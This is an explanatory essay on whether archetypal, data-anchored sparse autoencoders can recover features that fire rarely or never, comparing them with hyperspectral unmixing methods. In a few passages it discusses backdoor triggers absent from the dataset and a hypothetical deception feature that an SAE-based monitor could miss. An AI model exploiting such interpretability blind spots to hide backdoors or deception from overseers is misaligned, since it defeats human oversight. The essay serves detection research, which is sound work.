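# Can data-anchored interpretability find features that rarely or never activate on the dataset?

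## What does it mean for an interpretability method to miss a feature?

Interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Each layer of a language or image model turns the input into a long list of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers represent. One popular family of methods records the numbers while the model runs over a large dataset, then searches for a set of recurring patterns that can be combined to reconstruct them. If the search goes well, a person can inspect each pattern and recognise what it represents, such as French text or the shadow of a dog.

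Some recent methods build each ingredient as a weighted average of the recordings. This makes the ingredients more consistent from one run to the next, but the methods may miss things in the model that the dataset rarely or never brings out. The usual example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that only a particular input pattern, the trigger, sets off. Whether a method that works from recordings can find such a thing depends a good deal on in what way the recordings are incomplete.

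### Activations and features

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one) or one patch of an image. For the image model DINOv2, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used it, that vector has 768 entries, so every activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that the model uses to represent something, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) helped to make standard. An activation h is then roughly a sum,

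h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature fires on the input at hand. Most of the f's are zero on any one input.

This hypothesis probably does not hold for everything a model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some language models arrange days, months and years in circles, which no single direction captures. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel and Wang, 2025) suggests that concepts in DINOv2 are better thought of as regions. But the methods discussed here look for directions, so it makes sense to ask first which directions they miss.

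A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but models can hold more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Shi et al., 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a two-dimensional layer and works through the arithmetic for any three features. The three directions are placed at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature fires, with strength t, projecting the activation onto each direction gives t for the first and −t/2 for the other two. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the strengths of all three features exactly.

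If two of the three features fire with equal strength, each reads as half its true value. If all three fire equally, they cancel and the activation is the zero vector, so no method can distinguish it from the activation on an input where no feature fired. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely fire together. Two independent features that each fire on one input in a hundred will fire together on one in ten thousand.

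### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

If the directions overlap, they cannot all line up with the network's own coordinates, and a method has to search for them. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most widely used tool for this. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and sets negative results to zero; some versions keep only the few largest. The outcome is the code, a long list of non-negative weights of which nearly all are zero. Its decoder then adds up a fixed set of directions in those proportions:

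ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

The method approximates an activation h with ĥ, a weighted sum of vectors d (usually with a constant vector added). Each d is an atom, and together the atoms form the dictionary. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues mostly used dictionaries with five times as many atoms as the activation has entries, or 3,840 atoms. The residual, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the sum fails to rebuild.

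Training reduces the average squared length of the residual over the dataset, while a penalty or a hard cap limits the number of atoms in use. This objective does not include the model's features. It favors atoms that reduce squared error while keeping the number in use low, and researchers hope that these atoms are the model's own features.

Because the loss is averaged over tokens, the effect of missing a feature depends on how often it fires. Suppose a feature fires on a share p of the tokens and adds a vector of squared length s each time. If the dictionary reconstructs everything else but leaves out this feature, the average loss rises by at most p × s. For a feature that fires on one token in a million to have the same bound as one that fires on every token, its s would have to be a million times larger.

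How large a feature is in the activations is also a poor guide to how much it matters to the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 atoms for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When Braun and colleagues trained an SAE to preserve both the output and later activations, it used two atoms there.

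It makes sense to say that a dictionary misses a feature when none of its atoms points even roughly in the feature's direction. A dictionary with low reconstruction error can still miss a feature, and a very small example shows why.

### Hulls, cones and archetypes

If you stretch a rubber band around some nails in a board, the band and everything inside it form the convex hull of the nails. *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (Bauckhage, 2014) defines the hull as the set of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The cone drops the requirement that the weights sum to one, so it also includes every point you can reach by moving a point of the hull directly toward or away from an origin marked on the board. If the origin is outside the band, the cone is the narrowest wedge from the origin that contains the whole hull.

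Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, one along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical, and the dataset yields the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3). Their hull is a triangle, and their cone is the wedge between the ray through (3, 1) and the ray through (1, 3). Both axes lie outside the wedge, each about 18 degrees from the nearest edge.

A dictionary with atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3) reconstructs all three activations perfectly, using one atom for each of the first two and three quarters of both atoms for the third. The true features also reconstruct all three perfectly, but each activation needs both features. On this dataset, the wrong dictionary therefore has the same error as the true one and is sparser, even though it misses both features. One more activation at (2, 0), where only the horizontal feature is active, would show that the dictionary is wrong, because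 no non-negative combination of (3, 1) and (1, 3) equals (2, 0).

The idea of building atoms from data is older than SAEs. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, started from problems such as a set of six head measurements on each of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army wanted for designing face masks. Principal components, the standard way to summarise such data, gave patterns that matched no possible head; in some of them the distance between two points on the head was negative. Cutler and Breiman asked instead for a few pure types, or archetypes, and tied them to the data in both directions:

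- each soldier is approximately a weighted average of the archetypes;
- each archetype is a weighted average of soldiers.

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the method chooses them to minimize the squared error. If there is more than one archetype, but fewer than the data has outermost points, at least one best solution has all its archetypes on the boundary of the hull. The archetypes are thus extreme cases but, in Cutler and Breiman's phrase, "not wholly mythological". *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as enclosing the data from the inside, unlike methods that shrink a container around the data from the outside.

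Fel and colleagues applied the second of the two ties to SAEs. In their archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of activations, while the codes only have to be non-negative, so the atoms stay in the hull and the reconstructions stay in the cone. They wanted stability, because two ordinary SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn very different dictionaries. From here on, a dictionary is data-anchored if its atoms must be, or stay close to, averages of data points. Anchoring might limit which directions the atoms can take. In the toy dataset, no strictly anchored atom can point along either axis, because there are only those three activations to average.

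### The same geometry in pictures of the ground

Remote sensing researchers met this problem decades earlier. A hyperspectral camera records the brightness of light in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for every pixel, and the resulting spectrum can identify the material on the ground. But *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026) puts a typical satellite pixel at around 30 metres, so one pixel often covers several materials. Hyperspectral unmixing uses the blended spectra to estimate the spectra of the pure materials, called endmembers, and each material's share of each pixel, called its abundance. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, give the example of a pixel that is 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree.

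The usual model is the linear equation y = Ea + n, where y is the spectrum of a pixel, E is a matrix with one endmember per column, a is the list of abundances and n is noise. Abundances cannot be negative, and they sum to one because they are shares of an area. A pixel that contains only one material is called a pure pixel, and its spectrum is that material's endmember plus noise. Many extraction methods assume that the image has at least one pure pixel for every material. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses this assumption and ways of doing without it. The assumption is strong because pure pixels are rare in most situations, as *Theoretical and Practical Progress in Hyperspectral Pixel Unmixing with Large Spectral Libraries* (Preston and Basener, 2024) notes. For example, a pixel that catches a car will generally also catch some of the road around it.

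The terms line up with those for SAEs as follows.

| Unmixing | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| spectrum of one pixel | activation for one token or patch |
| wavelength band | one entry of the activation |
| endmember | feature direction, which an atom tries to match |
| abundances | code |
| pure pixel | activation on which one feature fires alone |
| noise and model error | residual |

The match is not perfect, partly because codes do not sum to one, though abundances often don't in practice either. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012) point out in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* that when a material's brightness varies from pixel to pixel, the abundances stay non-negative but need not sum to one. The data then fill a cone, as SAE reconstructions do.

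A more serious difference is in the numbers. According to Preston and Basener, an image typically has five to ten endmembers and hundreds of bands, so each endmember can sit at its own corner of the data. A layer with more features than dimensions may have no such corners. For example, the cone of the three directions at 120 degrees is the entire plane, so its shape doesn't identify the features. Sparse unmixing is closer to the SAE setting. According to *MiSiSUn* (2026), it reconstructs each pixel from a few entries of an oversized dictionary and usually drops the sum-to-one rule, because that rule would make the common sparsity penalty, the sum of the weights, constant. Lessons from unmixing about corners and pure pixels should therefore apply only partly to neural networks.

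### Always mixed, rare or absent

A dataset can fail to show a feature properly in at least three ways. Aerial pictures provide everyday examples of each. The safety examples below are hypothetical.

**An always-mixed feature** fires on the dataset, perhaps often, but never without other features. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues give the example of mortar between bricks. When a pixel is wider than a brick, many pixels contain mortar, but all of them also contain brick. As a safety example, suppose a language model has a feature for deceiving its reader, and deception appears in the dataset only in fiction. Every activation in the dataset that uses the deception feature then also uses the fiction feature. A dictionary might contain a single atom for "characters who lie in stories", and a monitor based on this atom could fail to flag the model lying to a customer.

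**A rare feature** fires on very few data points, like a life raft that takes up one pixel in a million in a picture of open sea. The raft may fill its pixel completely, giving the image a pure example of it, but leaving it out would barely raise the average error that the algorithm minimises. A safety-relevant example might be a feature for nerve agent synthesis that fires on ten tokens out of a hundred million.

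An **absent feature**, also called a dormant feature, is one that the model has but that never fires on the dataset. No analysis of the model's activations on that dataset will extract it, and leaving it out of the dictionary does not increase reconstruction error. A backdoor's trigger feature could be absent if the trigger does not occur in the data.

These labels describe a feature relative to a dataset, so a feature that is absent from one collection of text may be common in another. They can also overlap. For example, a raft smaller than its pixel is both rare and always mixed. Distinguishing them is still useful because the causes differ. For an always-mixed feature, the data are plentiful but ambiguous, and more data of the same kind only adds more mixtures. It would help to find an input that activates the feature alone, or to allow atoms outside the hull, where both true directions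 lay in the toy example. For a rare feature, the evidence may already be in the dataset but get too little weight, so sampling or weighting the data differently could be enough.

A feature that is absent from the dataset is harder to find. Atoms that can move beyond the hull could reach its direction, but no term in the loss pulls them towards a direction that no activation contains. Finding such a feature deliberately seems to require new inputs that activate it or another source of information, such as the model's weights.

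## How does a data-anchored dictionary get its atoms, and which directions can it reach?

An archetypal SAE differs from an ordinary SAE only in its decoder, which restricts where atoms can lie in the space. Fel and colleagues intended this restriction to reduce disagreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose measured that disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs with 131,000 atoms on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed, and only 30% of the features recurred.

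The share of features that recur across seeds varies a lot with the number of atoms each activation uses. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share after a billion training tokens is about 64% with 64 atoms, about 56% with 128, and almost zero with 256.

When a feature appears in one dictionary but not in the next, a researcher can't easily tell which run to trust. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable atoms of different runs tend to fill the same low-dimensional subspaces, so the runs may just divide one region differently. But even two dictionaries that agree perfectly can both lack the same feature.

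### From activations to atoms

In its exact form, the method defines the dictionary as

D = WA

where A is a table with one activation per row, and each row of W holds the averaging weights for one atom. The difficulty is size. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million activations on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. For 3,840 atoms, W would need almost a trillion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore work in stages:

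1. They run k-means, a clustering algorithm, on the activations. It sorts them into 32,000 clusters and returns the average of each cluster, its centroid. The centroids form a much smaller table, C, which stays fixed from then on.
2. They set D = WC, so that each atom is a weighted average of centroids and W has only about 123 million entries. W starts as an identity matrix, which makes the first atom a copy of the first centroid, the next atom a copy of the next centroid, and so on. At every training step the code sets negative weights to zero and rescales each row to sum to one.
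3. For the relaxed version they set D = WC + Λ. Each row of Λ is an offset that moves one atom away from its average. The offsets start at zero, and if one grows longer than the relaxation bound δ, the code shortens it to δ.

The offsets partly make up for what clustering loses. Fel and colleagues prove that a smaller table is just as expressive if it contains the outermost points of the data. But an average of several different points is never an outermost point, so the hull of the centroids is smaller than the hull of the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) concede in their blog post on the method, *Archetypal SAEs*, that the shortcut reduces coverage somewhat.

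They also tried four other ways of choosing the smaller table. Three use outlier detectors, and the fourth projects the activations onto ten principal components and looks for the outermost points. K-means worked best on DINOv2. The paper describes it as capturing the data's "most frequent patterns", which is sensible for keeping average error low but worrying if the aim is to find a feature that fires on ten tokens.

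### Results on DINOv2

The most detailed comparison uses dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. The baseline is a TopK SAE, which keeps only the largest few codes, and the RA-SAE has the same kind of encoder.

| DINOv2, 2,000 atoms | TopK SAE | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of variance rebuilt) | 89.52% | 89.34% |
| Stability across runs (1 is best) | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Distance from data (0 is closest) | 0.551 | 0.060 |

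Anchoring barely reduces accuracy here. Fel and colleagues measure stability by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity, then reporting that average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They interpret a score near 0.5 to mean, to a first approximation, that half the atoms recur and the rest are new. It could also mean that every atom is about 57 degrees from its partner.

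To measure each atom's distance from the data, they find the activation closest to it in direction. The cosine similarity between the two averages 0.94 for anchored atoms and 0.45 for TopK atoms. They take closeness as a sign that the atoms represent something real.

If a feature appears only in mixtures, an atom's closeness to the data may be a bad sign. If the feature never supplies more than a fifth of an activation's squared length, and everything else in the activation is at right angles to it, the correct atom has a cosine similarity of at most √(1/5), or about 0.45, with any activation. That is also the TopK average. A poor score could therefore come from an atom that has drifted away from the data or from one that has correctly isolated a feature that appears only in mixtures. The measure in effect favors methods that make the pure-pixel assumption. As the paper notes, a method that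 picks its atoms straight from the data gets a perfect score of 0.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on mixtures. They made twelve sets of synthetic images, each image a collage of four different objects from a pool of 9 to 20, such as gems or playing cards. They then trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for these images, with exactly as many atoms as the pool had objects. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single code, with a threshold applied, predicted whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, the A-SAE averaged 94.8% and the TopK SAE 81.4%. When the pool has 20 objects, a code that never fires is already right for 80% of images, so the gap is larger than it looks.

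No object ever appeared alone in these collages, so atoms made of averages can evidently represent some features that only occur mixed with others. The conditions were favourable, though, because every object appeared in about a fifth of the images or more, with varying combinations of other objects.

Anchored dictionaries also came closer to the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. On the vision model ConvNeXt, with 32,000 atoms, the average best match was 0.40 for the A-SAE and 0.17 for the TopK SAE. ImageNet has over a thousand pictures per class on average, so this benchmark doesn't test rare or absent features.

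### Where the stability comes from

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the high stability to the starting point. Two RA-SAE runs use the same centroids and start with W as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so their dictionaries are identical before training, although their encoders differ. Two ordinary SAEs start from unrelated random dictionaries. Comparing the final dictionaries therefore can't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the shared start.

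To separate the effect of the anchor from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung trained an archetypal SAE without the anchor but with the same starting point. They froze W, lifted the bound on Λ and started Λ at the centroids, which leaves an ordinary SAE whose atoms begin as centroids. They also built that ordinary SAE directly and got identical results. They tested DINOv2 on pictures of rabbits and the middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. In their results, distance is one minus the average cosine similarity of paired atoms, so lower means more stable.

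| | Ordinary SAE, random start | Archetypal SAE | Ordinary SAE, centroid start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between runs, DINOv2 | 0.433 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Distance between runs, Pythia-160m | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.112 |
| R², DINOv2 | 0.573 | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| R², Pythia-160m | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.914 |

Fel and colleagues found that the archetypal SAE was more stable than a randomly initialized SAE. But keeping its initialization and removing the anchor made the runs agree even more closely.

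Brzozowski and Chung then gave two archetypal SAEs different random values of W and Λ and followed them over 50 million tokens on Pythia-160m. The average distance from each atom to its nearest counterpart in the other SAE fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary SAEs from random starts, it fell to 0.17. Training on the data therefore brought the anchored dictionaries closer together, but more slowly than the ordinary ones.

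In the original paper, Fel and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart two anchored dictionaries can be, but it doesn't imply that separate runs converge. If both runs use the same data, the bound reduces to 2√k times the overall size of the data table, where k is the number of atoms. Any two sets of k weighted averages of the data satisfy this bound, however different they are.

Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they used the reference code's default settings without a sweep and tested only one image class and one layer of one language model. They note that longer training could change the order. They didn't rerun the full ImageNet experiment, and they leave open whether anchoring has benefits other than stability. Neither the collage test nor the classifier test included an ordinary SAE started from centroids, so the starting point may have helped in those tests too.

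Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. Fel and Wang, writing eight months before the critique, chose the method for its stability. On present evidence, I would not attribute that stability to the anchor, since the published code clearly shows the shared start and the only experiments that remove the shared start are evidence against the anchor being the cause.

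For missed features, the loss of accuracy may matter more than the stability. On Pythia-160m, the share of variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose from 6% to 24% with the anchor. It was 9% for the ordinary SAE that started from the same centroids, so most of the increase came from the anchor itself. *HiPACE* (2026) also reports a collapse of archetypal SAEs on Pythia activations. The anchored atoms may have been unable to point in some of the directions needed to represent the data.

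### The cone matters more than the hull

The hull of the centroids limits where an atom can be, but an atom's length matters much less than its direction. A code of 10 on an atom of length 0.1 adds the same vector as a code of 1 on an atom of length 1 in the same direction. Since codes can be any non-negative size, the available directions are those in the cone of C, which contains every direction that a weighted average of centroids can have. According to the documentation for the method's software, the Kempner Institute's *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, the software by default also trains a positive multiplier that rescales the atoms, so the hull no longer limits their length.

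How much of the space the cone covers depends on whether researchers centre the activations first, which means subtracting the average activation from each one. Centred activations sum to zero. If cluster j has nⱼ activations and centroid cⱼ, it contributes nⱼcⱼ to that sum, so

n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + … = 0

Now take any vector v. If the centroids span the space, some combination of them equals v:

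v = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

Some of the a's may be negative, which an anchored atom does not allow. But adding t times the first sum adds nothing, because that sum is zero:

v = (a₁ + tn₁)c₁ + (a₂ + tn₂)c₂ + (a₃ + tn₃)c₃ + …

For a large enough t, every coefficient is positive, so v is in the cone. Since v can be any vector, the cone is the whole space. Dividing the coefficients by their total gives weights that sum to one, and these weights define a permitted atom in the direction of v. An atom can therefore point in any direction, though it may be very short.

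In the earlier toy dataset, with activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), neither axis is in the cone before centring. Subtracting the average activation, (7/3, 7/3), leaves (2/3, −4/3), (−4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3). One third of the first vector plus two thirds of the last is (2/3, 0), which lies along the horizontal axis. One third of the second plus two thirds of the last is (0, 2/3), which lies along the vertical axis. After centring, the cone therefore contains both true features.

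Training may still not choose those two atoms. With only them, no non-negative code can rebuild (2/3, −4/3), which contains less of the vertical feature than average. The dictionary would also need a third atom pointing down, or a constant vector that undoes the centring. This is less of a problem for sparse features, because a feature that is usually off has an average close to zero.

Averaging can help even with features that never fire alone. If features fire independently of one another, then among the activations where one feature fires, the others are as common as they are in the whole dataset. Subtracting the overall average from the average of those activations therefore cancels the other features and leaves a vector that points along the one feature. This is probably part of why anchored atoms did well on the collages.

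The cancellation fails if another feature always accompanies the target feature. If deception appears only in fiction, the average over deceptive tokens also contains the fiction feature, because fiction is more common among those tokens than elsewhere. Isolating deception requires a positive weight on the average over deceptive fiction and a negative weight on the average over honest fiction. Centred centroids can imitate the negative weight, as the derivation shows. But the training objective favours sparsity, and one atom for deceptive fiction can reconstruct the deceptive passages more sparsely than separate atoms for deception and fiction can.

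Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations. If their centroids spanned the space, the loss of R² on Pythia-160m can't come from excluded directions. It may come from very short atoms, or from the difficulty of training W to find the right averages.

### What happens without centring

It isn't clear which case applies to the original results. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, subtracting the mean of each coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation. That would give a cone that covers the whole space. But Brzozowski and Chung audited the released notebook and library and found neither centring nor standardisation.

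The published results weakly suggest that the activations were not centred. A dictionary's stable rank is the total squared length of its atoms divided by the part that lies along their strongest single direction. It is 5.89 for the RA-SAE and 141.6 for the TopK SAE, so one direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length in the anchored dictionary and less than 1% in the free one. Uncentred activations would produce this pattern, because every average of them contains some of the same mean, but centred data with one dominant direction could produce it too.

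Without centring, the anchor can exclude some directions. Suppose every centroid lies within 60 degrees of the mean activation. Every weighted average of centroids then does too, so a feature at right angles to the mean is at least 30 degrees from the nearest possible atom, and a feature opposite to the mean is at least 120 degrees away.

Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine similarity between centroids of 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160m, which fell to roughly zero after centring. Before centring, a typical centroid is therefore about 55 degrees from the common direction. The shared mean also inflates any stability score based on cosines, because it makes atoms look alike even when they otherwise differ. But the average similarity doesn't determine how many directions the anchor excludes, because the cone can still be the whole space if the outlying centroids surround the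 origin.

In other models, the exclusion would be severe. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures the ratio of the mean activation's length to the spread around it, across 454 combinations of model and layer. The ratio is below 1 for the language model GPT-2, but about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. At a ratio of 15, a typical activation is only about 4 degrees from the mean, so nearly all strictly anchored atoms built from uncentred data would point in about the same direction.

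Ordinary SAEs also have trouble with such data. Simon and colleagues found that 98% of atoms on AlphaFold3 were dead at the start of training, meaning they fired on no input, and that centring cut this to under 5%. This is a good reason to centre whether or not the dictionary has an anchor.

Fel and colleagues also prove that the rank of an anchored dictionary can't exceed the rank of the data. The rank is the number of independent directions that a set of vectors spans. This bound restricts the dictionary only if the activations, or the centroids, span fewer than the layer's 768 dimensions. For example, 500 centroids span at most 500 dimensions, so a strictly anchored atom couldn't have any component in the remaining 268. With 32,000 centroids this is unlikely to be a problem, unless the dataset is very narrow.

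### What clustering does to rare tokens

Even if the dictionary can reach every direction, a rare feature may barely change the centroids. Dividing 250 million tokens among 32,000 clusters gives about 7,800 tokens per cluster. Suppose a feature fires on only ten tokens in the dataset, all in one cluster of that size. If the feature adds a vector of length 10 to each of the ten activations, it moves the centroid by only 0.013, because the ten tokens are 0.13% of the cluster. The ten tokens could also fall in ten different clusters, since k-means groups activations by everything they contain, and each centroid would then move a tenth as far.

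A weighted average of centroids can't extend further in any direction than the furthest centroid does. If no other centroid extends in the rare feature's direction, an atom that points purely along it can be at most 0.013 long, and its code would have to be about 780 to rebuild the feature at full strength. The trainable multiplier could fix the length, but W would still have to balance the centroids so precisely that their components in every other direction cancelled out. Training seems very unlikely to find this balance for only ten tokens.

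The ten tokens would fare better with a centroid of their own, and it is possible to estimate when k-means should give them one. The algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance between the activations and their centroids. A separate centroid for the ten tokens lowers the total by about 10Δ², where Δ is the distance from their average to the centroid they would otherwise share. The alternative is to spend that centroid on splitting an ordinary cluster in two. If the cluster has a bell-shaped spread with standard deviation σ along its widest direction, the split lowers the total by about 7,800 × 0.64σ². The ten tokens come out ahead only if

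Δ > √(7,800 × 0.64 / 10) σ ≈ 22σ

K-means can preserve a rare feature only if it moves the activation very far from its neighbours. A feature of ordinary strength on ten tokens would probably disappear into a larger cluster, while a group of a thousand tokens needs a distance of only a little over 2σ to stay separate.

This estimate is also optimistic, because k-means often doesn't find the best arrangement of centroids, and its result depends on where they start. If the 32,000 centroids start at randomly chosen tokens, the chance that at least one starts at one of the ten tokens is only about 0.13%.

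A feature can have its own centroid and still not get an atom. In the 2,000-atom dictionary, only the first 2,000 of the 32,000 centroids (about 6%) start out as atoms. Any other centroid enters the dictionary only if some atom gains weight on it during training. That happens when moving the atom towards the centroid lowers the average error, and ten tokens out of 250 million contribute very little to that average.

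More centroids would help somewhat. Fel and Wang used 128,000 centroids and 32,000 atoms on about 1.4 million images with 261 tokens each. Clusters therefore averaged roughly 2,900 tokens, and ten tokens would make up 0.35% of a centroid.

They also found that concepts that fire rarely tend to have larger codes when they do fire. Strong features are more likely to get their own centroid, but the finding may not hold for rare features in general, because it covers only those the dictionary learned. A rare feature has to be strong to affect the loss at all, so weak ones may be missing from the sample.

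### Absent features in free and anchored dictionaries

An ordinary SAE has no centroids to dilute a feature, and its atoms can point anywhere. It might therefore seem better placed to find a feature that never fires on the dataset. The gradient that Fel and colleagues derive for its dictionary suggests otherwise. Rearranged, their formula moves atom j at each step by an amount proportional to

Σₜ zₜⱼ(hₜ − ĥₜ)

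which is the sum of the residuals over all tokens t, each weighted by the atom's code on that token. An atom thus moves towards whatever the dictionary is failing to rebuild on the tokens where the atom fires.

Suppose an absent feature has a direction u at right angles to every activation. The residuals can then have a component along u only if the atoms, from their random start, happen to point slightly that way. That component is error, which training reduces, so a free dictionary can only move away from u.

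Some atoms never fire, and Simon and colleagues explain that these receive no gradient and stay where they are. One of them could start near u by chance, but among 3,840 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with it, which is more than 80 degrees away. The usual techniques for reviving dead atoms don't make this more likely, because they also depend on what the data contain. They train the dead atoms to rebuild the residual, or restart them in directions where the reconstruction error is high.

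The atoms in an anchored dictionary start with no component along u, because they are averages of centroids, which are averages of activations that have no component along u. In the relaxed version, the offset Λ could add one, but Λ starts at zero and gets its gradient from the same residuals as a free atom.

In a layer with many features, u probably overlaps with the directions of other features. The activations then have components along u, and an atom may end up near u by coincidence, but those components come from features that did fire. Two models could produce identical activations on the dataset even if only one of them had the absent feature. The same training run would then give both models the same dictionary, whether or not the dictionary is anchored.

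Anchoring therefore does little to worsen the problem of a backdoor trigger that never fires on the dataset. It does more harm to features that the data do contain. Clustering can obscure a rare feature that an ordinary SAE could, at least in principle, learn from individual tokens. Without centring, the anchor may also rule out the direction of a feature that always appears mixed with others. Centring easily fixes the excluded directions, but it doesn't stop clustering from diluting rare tokens.

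## What does hyperspectral unmixing recover when no pixel is pure?

In remote sensing, a material that never fills a whole pixel is analogous to a feature that always appears mixed with others. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than thirty years. Some methods build endmembers, the spectra of pure materials, from the pixels, much as a data-anchored dictionary builds atoms from activations. Others search outside the data and, under certain conditions, provably find the correct endmembers even though no pixel shows them.

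Both approaches rely on the shape of the data. If every pixel is a weighted average of N endmembers, the pixels lie inside a simplex, which is a line segment for two endmembers, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The endmembers are its corners, so unmixing means finding them from the points inside.

### Taking the corners from the pixels

If the image has a pure pixel for every material, there is a pixel on every corner, and fast methods can pick it out. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe the best-known ones:

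- The pixel purity index (PPI) projects all pixels onto a large number of random lines and counts how often each pixel lands at the end of a line. The pixels with the highest counts are the purest.
- N-FINDR inflates a simplex inside the data until it has found the set of pixels that spans the largest volume.
- Vertex component analysis (VCA) picks endmembers one at a time. It projects the pixels onto a direction at right angles to the endmembers it already has, and takes the most extreme pixel as the next one.

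All three return pixels from the image. If no pixel is more than 80% tree, none of them can return a spectrum that is more than 80% tree. *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Chi and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that N-FINDR's largest-volume rule, known as Winter's criterion, can't identify the endmembers perfectly without pure pixels.

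A corner of a simplex is not a weighted average of any other points in the simplex. If no pixel sits on the corner, then no average of pixels does either, so archetypal analysis has the same limit. Averaging pixels that are at most 80% tree reduces noise, which is a good reason to prefer averages to single pixels, but the resulting spectrum is still at most 80% tree.

### Shrinking a simplex around the pixels

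In the early 1990s, Craig proposed working from the outside. Of all the simplexes that contain every pixel, Craig's criterion takes the smallest:

minimise the volume of the simplex with corners b₁, …, b_N, subject to every pixel lying inside it

The corners can lie outside the hull of the data because they don't have to be pixels or averages of pixels. The preference for a small volume keeps them from being arbitrarily far from the data.

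Finding the exact minimum-volume simplex is NP-hard, so researchers use approximations. MVES (minimum-volume enclosing simplex) solves a series of linear programs, and MVSA (minimum-volume simplex analysis) uses a series of linear approximations. SISAL, a faster relative of MVSA, lets pixels fall slightly outside the simplex but penalizes them when they do. Rasti and colleagues credit this tolerance for SISAL's robustness to noise.

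The pixels on the faces of the simplex matter most here. Each face contains the mixtures that lack one material. In a triangle of tree, soil and water, for example, the side between tree and soil contains the pixels without water. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with data that have at least N − 1 pixels on each face. If no pixels lie near the faces, the smallest simplex is smaller than the true one.

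The enclosing method looks promising for neural networks. For each feature, it needs inputs on which that feature is off, not inputs on which it fires alone, and sparse features are off most of the time. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about hyperspectral images, where most pixels contain only a few of the materials. However, the pixels also have to be spread widely enough over each face.

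### How pure the pixels have to be

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, worked out how much mixing Craig's criterion can tolerate. They measure a pixel's purity by the length of its abundance vector, √(a₁² + … + a_N²). This is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√N for an even mixture of everything. They then define two numbers for the whole image:

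- ρ is the purity of the purest pixel.
- γ is the largest r for which the hull of the pixels' abundances contains every possible mixture of purity up to r.

A single pure pixel makes ρ equal to 1, but γ is high only if the data extend far towards every corner. For three or more endmembers and no noise, the paper proves two results:

- If the true simplex is the only smallest one, then ρ > 1/√(N − 1).
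- If γ > 1/√(N − 1), then the true simplex is the only smallest one.

The threshold is 0.71 for three endmembers, 0.5 for five and 0.33 for ten, so the method tolerates heavier mixing when there are more endmembers.

The case of three endmembers, whose mixtures form a triangle, explains the threshold. Mixtures of purity up to 0.71 fill the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. If all the pixels lie in that circle, rotating the triangle about the circle's center by any angle gives another triangle of the same area that still encloses them, so the true triangle can't be identified from the data. If the hull of the pixels contains a larger disc, cut off where it crosses the triangle's sides, the flat edges left by the cuts fix the triangle's position.

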